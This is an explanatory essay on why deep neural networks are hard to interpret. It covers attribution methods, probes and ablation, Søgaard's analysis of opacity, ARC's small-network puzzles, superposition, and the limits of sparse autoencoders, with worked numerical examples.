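# Why deep learning models are hard to interpret, and whether accuracy and understanding must be pursued together

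## Networks, accuracy and what it means to understand a model

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that makes predictions by passing data through many layers of simple arithmetic. These models, called deep neural networks, sort photographs, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Those rules are encoded in numbers set during training, often billions of them. Experts who inspect the numbers usually cannot explain why the network made a particular prediction, a condition known as opacity. Interpretability, the opposite of opacity, is the degree to which people can explain and predict what a model does from its structure or from faithful descriptions of it. A description is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes.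 Interpretability is also the name of a research field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to work on small networks in the 1980s and earlier.

### Layers, parameters and training

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

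The ReLU's bend at zero matters because it makes the function nonlinear. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), shows that without a nonlinear function, a stack of any number of layers computes only a weighted sum of the inputs. The chapter also explains that the layers before the last one are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the others should do.

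Training begins from small random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, or labels, on a set of training examples; the average squared error is a simple one. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in steps. For each parameter θ it computes the slope ∂J/∂θ, the rate at which the loss J rises as θ rises, and applies the update

θ ← θ − η · ∂J/∂θ

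where η is a small step size. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The procedure repeats, often many thousands of times, until the loss is very low or stops falling.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training and count how often the finished network gets those examples right. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on this held-out data, though people also use the word loosely for other measures of predictive performance. As Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, developers typically split one pool of data at random, so any quirk of the pool appears in both the training and held-out data. A later magazine version of the paper gives the example of a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects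 are basketballs. A classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will score well on the held-out pictures too. Colour here is a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is about.

### A network small enough to read

The textbook chapter works through a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose task is to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this. The best one, by squared error, gives 0.5 for all four possible inputs. Two hidden units are enough:

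h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A person can work out what this network does directly from its weights. On these inputs, h1 counts how many are on, and h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus 2 when both are on. Deleting h2 (holding it at zero) confirms this explanation, because only the answer for (1,1) changes, from 0 to 2. The network then just counts the inputs that are on. If any output above one half counts as a yes, it now computes "at least one" instead of "exactly one".

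The same example shows how gradient descent works. If the weight w on h2 is −1 instead of −2 and all the other parameters are already correct, the network outputs 1 for (1,1), where the right answer is 0, and makes no other mistake. Its mean squared error over the four inputs is (2 + w)²/4, and the slope of that error is (2 + w)/2, or 0.5 at w = −1. With a step size of 1, the first update moves w to −1.5, and the next two move it to −1.75 and −1.875, halving the distance to −2 each time. Real training starts from random values and moves all the parameters at once. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, training would usually not arrive at whole numbers like these, even on this task.

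Gradients have another use, in explaining predictions. Here one takes the slope of the output with respect to each input, with the parameters held fixed. At (1,1) both units are active, so near that point

y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

and the slope is −1 for each input. As an explanation, this amounts to the claim that each input holds the output down. For one input at a time the claim is right, since switching off x1 alone takes the output from 0 to 1. Now switch off both. Each input changes by −1, so the slopes predict a change of (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +2. The actual change is 0, because the network outputs 0 at (0,0) just as it does at (1,1). On the straight path between the two points the output climbs to 1 at the midpoint, where h2 reaches zero, and then falls back, because from there on the slope for each input is +1. The gradient at (1,1) contains no trace of that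 turn.

Gradients can also go wrong in other ways. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an even simpler example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1, so x is responsible for the whole change. But the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient method gives x a score of zero there.

Perfect accuracy does not show how a network works, either. Take a different pair of units, a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x2 − x1), and let y = a + b. This network compares its inputs, whereas the earlier one counts them, but both give the same four answers when the inputs are zeros and ones. On the input (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. A test restricted to zeros and ones therefore cannot distinguish them, but their weights are immediately seen to differ. Barez and colleagues make the same point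 about large models, where one of two networks with identical behaviour may rely on robust properties of the input and the other on shortcuts.

### Tools for networks too large to read

The two-unit network has nine parameters, including two biases that are zero. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Nobody can read such a model weight by weight, so researchers use tools to answer narrower questions about it.

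Feature attribution scores each input's influence on one prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for pictures using the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel, and a saliency map shows the pixels with large slopes as bright. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular variant explained step by step in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each channel of that layer is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heatmap of the regions that count towards the class.

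Occlusion doesn't use gradients. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version by Zeiler and Fergus, in which the researcher covers one part of a picture after another with a grey patch and records the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A large drop marks an important region. The method needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, while gradient methods also need access to the weights and activations, known as white-box access. But occlusion can fail in the same way as the gradient did for the two-unit network. Covering that network's inputs one at a time at (1,1) gives +1 for each, and the sum is not the effect of covering both.

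The remaining tools work on the inside of the network. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it there. In the two-unit network, a probe on h1 alone would detect "both inputs on" without error, because h1 is then 2. But the network's correction for that case comes entirely from h2.

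One has to interfere with a component to find out what it does. Ablation removes the component, as in the deletion of h2 above, and compares the outputs before and after. Steering adds something to the activations. Adding 0.5 to h2 on the input (1,0) changes the output from 1 to 0, the correct output for (1,1). In a large network, steering usually adds a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many units. These interventions give causal evidence that a probe cannot, although Barez and colleagues caution that changing a behaviour achieves much less than identifying the mechanism behind it.

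A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and it often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions φ₁, φ₂, … and rewrites each pattern of activations h as a sum h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ in which most coefficients αᵢ are zero. Researchers examine which inputs make a coefficient large and try to name the feature. By mid-2024 they were using this method to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Many of these features may have no causal effect on the model's output, so researchers need to test each one by intervention.

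### Readable models and explanations after the fact

All of these tools produce post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method describes an existing model. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but it can be unfaithful to what the model computes. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own description, but a model that simple may not predict well enough.

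Lipton examined the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and found that people used "interpretable" to mean several different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and intermediate calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. We can prove that training converges to a unique solution for a linear model, but not for a deep network. The two-unit network has the first two properties but lacks the third, because different random starts can lead to different solutions.

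The claim that linear models are interpretable is much weaker when these properties are considered separately. A weighted sum of ten thousand inputs is not simulatable, and a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact network. Linear models can also fail to be decomposable, even when their weights look meaningful. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's performance, and those inputs may have little meaning to people.

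Interpretability can also mean post-hoc explanation. This is the only sense in which people are interpretable, since they explain their decisions without access to the workings of their own brains. Lipton warns that a method tuned to produce explanations people like could mislead, just as admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or gender.

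Nine years after Lipton's article, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) still found no agreed definition of interpretability, and proposed one in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They call a model interpretable to a person if that person, given the same input in human terms, reasons to the same result as the model. Under this definition, interpretability depends on the person and can be partial. For example, someone who applies the rule "exactly one" will match the two-unit network on all four of its proper inputs but have no answer for (0.5, 0.5). Checking every input is impractical for anything larger. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible 10-by-10 images made of black or white pixels, so the check has to use a much smaller set of concepts that capture the information relevant to the task.

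People also want interpretability for different reasons. Lipton observes that they want it when performance on test data does not capture what matters in use. If trusting a model just means expecting it to predict well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Other aims are harder to meet through accuracy alone. A scientist may hope that a model's associations will suggest causes to test, as the association between thalidomide and birth defects did. A lender needs credit scores to stay valid when applicants learn to game them, for instance by requesting higher credit limits to lower their debt ratio without spending less. A court that uses predictions of reoffending has to know whether they discriminate by race, and an accuracy figure gives little assurance that they do not.

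So it matters why someone wants to understand a model, and this raises three questions. Which properties of deep networks make them opaque? Do accuracy and understanding compete, so that a readable model must predict worse, or does progress on one help the other? And can a method developed to make models more accurate also be useful in an audit, which examines whether a model has a specified or suspected fault, such as bias against a group or reliance on an input that its users do not know about?

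## Opacity: which properties of a deep network make it hard to interpret

An expert can explain the two-unit network from its weights but not a network that sorts photographs, although both are made of the same kinds of parts. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Anders Søgaard examines five properties that people have blamed for this difference.

He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. A doctor's reasons for a cancer diagnosis can likewise refer to the case at hand ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past experience ("your symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer").

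Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by adding a suspected property to a model that people can already read and checking whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. The opposite test, removing a property from an opaque network and checking whether it becomes readable, fails if there is more than one cause. Similarly, a book that is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

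He starts with decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. His example checks colour and shape, and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. With "red" and "box" as the inputs, this is the "exactly one" rule that the two-unit network computes. A Naive Bayes classifier learns how often each input occurs with each label, treating the inputs separately. To classify a film review, it multiplies the probabilities of the review's words in positive reviews, does the same for negative reviews, adjusts each product for how common the label is, and picks the label with the larger result. When these models are small, a person can apply them and work out their parameters by hand.

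### The five suspects

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (hidden units without a fixed meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training on ordered batches) | No | Yes, unless the order is certain not to matter |

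One argument that size makes a model opaque rests on the limits of human memory. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus in 2016 that to understand AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, one would need some understanding of its 60 million weights. Nor could any reader keep track of a decision tree with a million nested questions. Naive Bayes is a less obvious case, because its parameters are independent and one could read them one at a time. Søgaard answers that many problems have no solution that relies on only a few inputs. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. One can still roughly explain the second result by saying that the eight outweigh the four, but a long enough text has more words to weigh than anyone can keep in mind. Even a huge Naive Bayes model isn't training-opaque,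 however, because each parameter is a simple statistic of the data.

Continuity and nonlinearity do not explain why deep networks are hard to interpret, because some readable models have these properties too. Naive Bayes computes with continuous probabilities, and small decision trees are nonlinear. People also deal with functions like the ReLU, for example when a tax applies only above a threshold. Two such rules in a row are still manageable. Suppose f = 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and f = x otherwise, and g = 4f + 3 if f is above 15 and g = f otherwise. The result is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Søgaard accepts that a long series of rules would be hard to follow, but he attributes this to the length of the series, which is a matter of size. If he is right, converting a large network's values to zeros and ones will not make it readable.

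Søgaard uses "instrumentality" to mean that nobody assigns a meaning to a network's hidden units. Intermediate quantities are also common in science, and they need not make a model hard to read. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to read than one that splits on volume and density. The unit h1 in the two-unit network had no label either, but it is easy to see that it acts as a counter. Hidden units in large networks may be much harder to name, especially if networks store more features than they have neurons (superposition), but Søgaard again attributes the difficulty of complex combinations to size.

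Incrementality matters because gradient descent usually processes the data in small batches, and the result can depend on their order. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, which it predicts for every example. It starts at w = 0 and moves w halfway towards the label of each example it receives. Labels 0 and 1, in that order, leave w at 0.5, but the opposite order leaves it at 0.25. A model that averages the labels gets 0.5 either way. Naive Bayes is also unaffected, because its counts don't depend on the order of the data. Some incremental methods don't depend on order either, such as the tree-building algorithm ID5R, which takes examples one at a time but always builds the same tree from the same data.

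Whether or how a network was trained does not affect its inference-opacity. Randomly chosen starting parameters could, with a tiny probability, exactly match those of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to interpret.

### Whether a full record of training would help

Søgaard holds that a network's training is inaccessible only to those who lack its history. Even with the history, there is a lot to summarise, because a network with a million parameters goes through 10¹² individual updates in a million batches. Stein and Raidl (2026), however, argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that developers who have the code, the data and every setting may still be unable to predict even roughly how training will go.

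Feedback during training is one reason deep networks are hard to interpret. The update to each weight depends on the current values of the other weights and then affects their later updates. Another reason is sensitivity to starting conditions, which Stein and Raidl illustrate with a formula from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x). Applying it ten times gives about 0.530 when starting from 0.51, but about 0.996 when starting from 0.52. Their evidence for networks is weaker, because it concerns changes to the rule for drawing the random starting weights rather than tiny changes in the weights themselves. In one experiment they cite, a network learned under one rule but not under another that differed in a single parameter. They acknowledge that people may disagree about whether this is a small change.

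Comparisons of trained networks also suggest that the data and the task leave much of a network's internal workings undetermined. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks with equal performance could have very different internal solutions. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Depending on the training settings, the networks learned one of two recognisable algorithms or something more complicated, and some ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

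### Size or interaction

Søgaard's conclusion about size depends on how parameters are added. In a larger Naive Bayes model, each new parameter is one more thing a reader has to weigh. But parameters can also be redundant. Without nonlinear functions, a million-parameter stack of layers with two inputs and one output reduces to y = ax₁ + bx₂ + c, and an expert can find those three numbers by multiplying the layers together. With ReLUs between the layers, this reduction no longer works in general. So although nonlinearity doesn't make a small tree hard to interpret, it can determine whether a large network has a short description. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a toy example in which a network with more parameters has a simpler algorithm, but offers it as a suggestion, not as proof.

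Søgaard also proposes the hypothesis "No small models are inference-opaque", and reports that he found no counterexample in the literature. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has since published some candidate counterexamples. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained one with 10 parameters, which makes about one error in 13,000 lists, and believe they more or less understand one with 32. Despite substantial effort, they did not fully understand a network with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. Readers have since explained more of this network, though not all of it.

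The researchers could read five of the network's 16 hidden neurons, which form a nearly isolated group. One, for instance, approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the researchers could not work out their roles. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. They know how this network works, even though it has room for 726 weights, more than the trained one. People naturally understand what they have designed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is evidence against measuring opacity by the number of parameters.

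ARC sets a higher standard than Søgaard. It wants an explanation that lets someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing the network on random inputs. Søgaard asks only that an expert can say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and the 432-parameter network may partly meet that standard. Even so, 432 independent word statistics in a Naive Bayes model would be much easier to understand. Another example besides *AlgZoo* comes from *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023), which studied networks that only add up the absolute values of their inputs. The researchers expected one algorithm but found three.

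Interaction among a network's parts is a plausible explanation for its opacity. If 20 yes-or-no inputs each make a separate contribution, 20 weights and a constant describe the whole model. If the effect of each input can depend on all the others, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations to consider. In a footnote, Søgaard agrees that depth makes networks more complex by adding interactions, and that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses with a thousand. He still maintains that "across such architectures, opacity results from size". This makes his thesis very hard to refute, because he has already counted long series of rules and elaborate hidden variables as matters of size, and if interactions count too, almost any complicated model will confirm it.

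Developers should make models smaller if the number of parameters is the problem, and cut connections if interaction is the problem. Most attempts do both at once. *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics* (2022) reports that sparse networks were easier to interpret than dense ones, but the sparse networks also had far fewer parameters. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) instead measures opaque serial depth, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) loosely defines as the longest path through a model's computation that contains no step people can interpret. A huge language model can have a low opaque serial depth if it regularly writes out its intermediate reasoning in readable text.

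A related objection is that the five properties cause opacity in combination. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), for example, attributes opacity to very high dimensionality together with nonlinearity and the partly random way training sets the weights. Søgaard replies that not every deep network has all five properties, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others use binary parameters. The networks that matter are all large, instrumental and incremental. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of data, also have these three properties, yet people usually regard them as transparent.

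This reply has two weaknesses. Søgaard's test adds one property at a time, so it cannot detect opacity that arises only when two are present. Online random forests are also an awkward example for him, because a small forest shows that instrumentality and incrementality together don't cause inference-opacity, but a large one should be opaque by his own account of size. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a model becomes inference-opaque when its behaviour depends on more things than a person can consider, and that dense nonlinear interaction makes this happen with far fewer parameters.

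### Zerilli and Boge

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) gives interactions between inputs a larger role. Every machine learning model is tractable, meaning it consists of exact, computable operations. A model is intelligible if an expert can inspect it part by part, and fathomable (Lipton's term was "simulatable") if a person can take in the whole at once. Long lists of rules are intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks are only tractable, because nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs.

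Zerilli writes that linearity is what keeps a large model intelligible. Søgaard's counterexample is a small Naive Bayes model that reports "confident" whenever its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. This rule is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. The example refutes Zerilli's wording, but Zerilli also classes random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, and they are nonlinear. Interaction fits that classification better than linearity. Søgaard adds that one can generally rewrite a deep network as a decision tree, and concludes that only size can explain why some trees are readable and networks are not. But interaction is what makes such a tree so large, because the tree has to cover the different combinations of active and inactive units.

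Zerilli connects the problem to the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 about phenomena that depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like this, no short account of it can be complete.

The philosopher Florian Boge draws a different distinction. How-opacity is a lack of knowledge about how a network changes in response to data, and it roughly corresponds to training-opacity. What-opacity is a lack of knowledge about what the network has learned from the data that lets it predict successfully. In one of Boge's examples, from particle physics, researchers removed information about a physical quantity, such as a particle's mass, from the data and measured how much worse the network performed. They learned which quantities the network relied on, but nothing about how training had led it to rely on them.

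Boge believes that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard disagrees because several other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. This is a fair objection to the claim of uniqueness, but the distinction still holds, because Søgaard analyzes only the internal workings of a model, whereas what-opacity concerns the model's relation to the world. Someone can follow every step of the two-unit network without knowing whether its inputs represent switches or symptoms. Gim (2026), in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many explanation methods make the computation more visible without settling what the network has learned. A person who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut needs to know what it has learned.

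### Short explanations and faithful ones

Søgaard's remedy for inference-opacity is to approximate the large model with a smaller one. The approximation has to be short enough to understand and still match the original, and these aims conflict. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out a lot, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. He expresses the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

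Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θₐ‖₀

Here yᵢᵒ is the original model's output on example i, yᵢᵃ is the approximation's output, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The term ‖θₐ‖₀ is the number of nonzero parameters in the approximation, and λ is the penalty for each one.

For example, we can score three possible summaries of the two-unit network by their squared error over its four inputs: the network itself, the comparing network from the previous section (which gives the same four answers), and a constant output of 0.5.

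| Summary | Total error | Nonzero parameters | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| The comparing network | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The lowest score is best. When the penalty per parameter is high (λ = 0.3), the constant scores best, although it explains nothing. When the penalty is low, the comparing network scores best, but it gives a false account of the original network, which counts its inputs rather than comparing them. The formula does not penalize this error because it tests a summary only by whether its outputs match on a set of examples, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

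For large models, even the weaker requirement is hard to meet with something readable. Developers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, but this leaves 50,000 out of a million, and the same cut would leave 140 billion in Kimi K3. Saliency maps are much shorter, with one number per input, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable. Small models trained to imitate large ones show that some behaviour compresses well. But when behaviour depends on many interacting details, any summary short enough to read must omit some of them, and the reader cannot tell from the summary which inputs it gets wrong.

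A summary of a model can leave things out and still be useful. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) notes that idealised scientific models provide genuine understanding even though they misrepresent the things they describe. A summary's purpose determines what it can safely omit. A list of the main factors in a bank's lending model may be enough for an applicant who wants to improve their chances, but it would be of little use to an investigator who suspects that the model treats a small group of applicants differently.

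### Compared with people

Opacity matters in practice only if a more transparent alternative exists, and the alternative to a network is often a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows. He noticed her looking at them and suspects they led to the diagnosis. Mary may sincerely deny it, but people's reports about their own reasons can be unreliable, and nobody can inspect her reasoning directly. She may also have forgotten the earlier patients, in which case the origin of her bias is lost.

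One could print out every step of a network's computation. For Kimi K3, at one multiplication per active parameter and 50 to a page, the printout would fill about two billion pages for each word or part of a word that the model processes. Both the network's reasoning and Mary's are too complex to follow, but Mary's is also inaccessible. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

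That advantage depends on access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that restrictions on access can make a model opaque whatever its nature. A patient whose hospital uses a company's secret model, for example, has no printout to examine. Mary can see Eric for the first time only once, but an investigator with access to the network can run it again on the same photograph of Eric with thinner eyebrows and compare every intermediate value.

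## Whether individual neurons have readable meanings

Comparing a network's intermediate values for two versions of Eric's photograph is informative only if the investigator knows what the neurons respond to. In the easiest case, each neuron has one meaning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, such a neuron's activation would be large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

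Some real neurons come close to this standard. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and *Curve Detectors* concludes from a series of tests that they have no meaningful second function. Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made it the standard example. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars have no relevant property in common and the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

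Language models have similar neurons. *DUNE* (2026) describes three from one layer of a small Gemma model. One responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. If many neurons are like this, we can't interpret a network neuron by neuron, because we can't tell from an active neuron which of its meanings applies.

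### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022, describes two opposing forces. Applying a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately encourages each feature to align with a single neuron. But when a network has more features to represent than neurons, it can store them as overlapping directions, which lets it behave like a larger network.

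Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths x1, x2 and x3, the two activations are h = x1·d1 + x2·d2 + x3·d3. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The product of any two different directions is −1/2, so the result for the first feature is

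ReLU(x1 − x2/2 − x3/2)

and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Active features (strength 1) | Activations of the two neurons | Features read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. The feature also adds −1/2 to each of the other two readings, but the ReLU sets these to zero. When two equally strong features are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none is active. If only two features are active and one is at most half as strong as the other, the weaker one is lost.

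Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drop feature 3, always reading it as zero. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. Dropping the third feature gives an expected squared error of p. With superposition, the squared error is 1/2 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are on, so the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

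| Chance that each feature is on | Error if feature 3 is dropped | Error with superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

Superposition does better whenever p is below about 46%, and for rare features it does much better. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks on similar tasks. When features were common, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, and when features were sparse (rarely active), they stored more. Language has many sparse features. For example, few sentences are about curling or tax law, and hardly any are about both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that very frequent features, or ones where errors are dangerous, may still need directions of their own. A large network also has more room than this example, because with thousands of dimensions a great many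 directions can be nearly perpendicular. Each collision then causes an error of far less than half a feature's strength.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. For example, when two neurons represent three features x1, x2 and x3, the first neuron's activation can be x1 − x2/2 − x3/2 and the second's (√3/2)(x2 − x3), so both respond to more than one feature. But a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily mean there is superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features. If one feature raises both activations equally, and the other raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, both neurons respond to both features. The features' directions are still perpendicular, so the network can recover each feature without error.

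### Trying to undo superposition

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions φᵢ by minimising

‖h − Σ αᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |αᵢ|

for the activations h that a model produces on many inputs. The first term measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs the activations. The second charges for each entry in proportion to how strongly the autoencoder uses it, which keeps most of the coefficients αᵢ at zero. Every φᵢ has length 1. In the three-feature example, if the features mostly occur alone, the activations lie on three rays from the origin. A dictionary containing d1, d2 and d3 can reconstruct each of them with a single entry, so training has a good chance of finding the true features.

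In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer language model and asked a rater to score how interpretable the model's neurons and the autoencoder's features were, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

But the dictionary depends on more than the model. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the activations are d1 + d2, which also has length 1. Reconstructing them from two entries adds 2λ to the loss, while a single entry pointing along d1 + d2 would add only λ. An autoencoder with a spare entry may therefore learn the combination as if it were a feature. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that a feature labelled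 "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

The reconstructions also lose information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting the damage into computing power is hard to do well.

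As a more basic check, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers (the standard design for language models), whose weights were random. The usual summary scores, including automated ratings of how easy the features are to explain, were similar to those for trained transformers. One possible reason is that text itself consists of many sparse features, and a random network largely preserves them. An autoencoder could then find a clean feature for the word "blue" even though the network does nothing with it. Some features in trained models clearly did come from learned computation, but a good average score is not evidence of that.

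In results published in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team trained classifiers, called probes, and then tried them on kinds of messages that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activations was almost perfect. A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature failed even on the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar messages but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had discarded relevant information. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. The task came with labelled examples, which an audit for an unknown fault does not have, so the result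 does not rule out every use of the method. Still, the result is hard to explain if the autoencoders had recovered the concepts that the model uses.

Some researchers responded by training transformers in which most weights are zero, hoping the neurons would be readable from the start. Others returned to studying the neurons of ordinary models.

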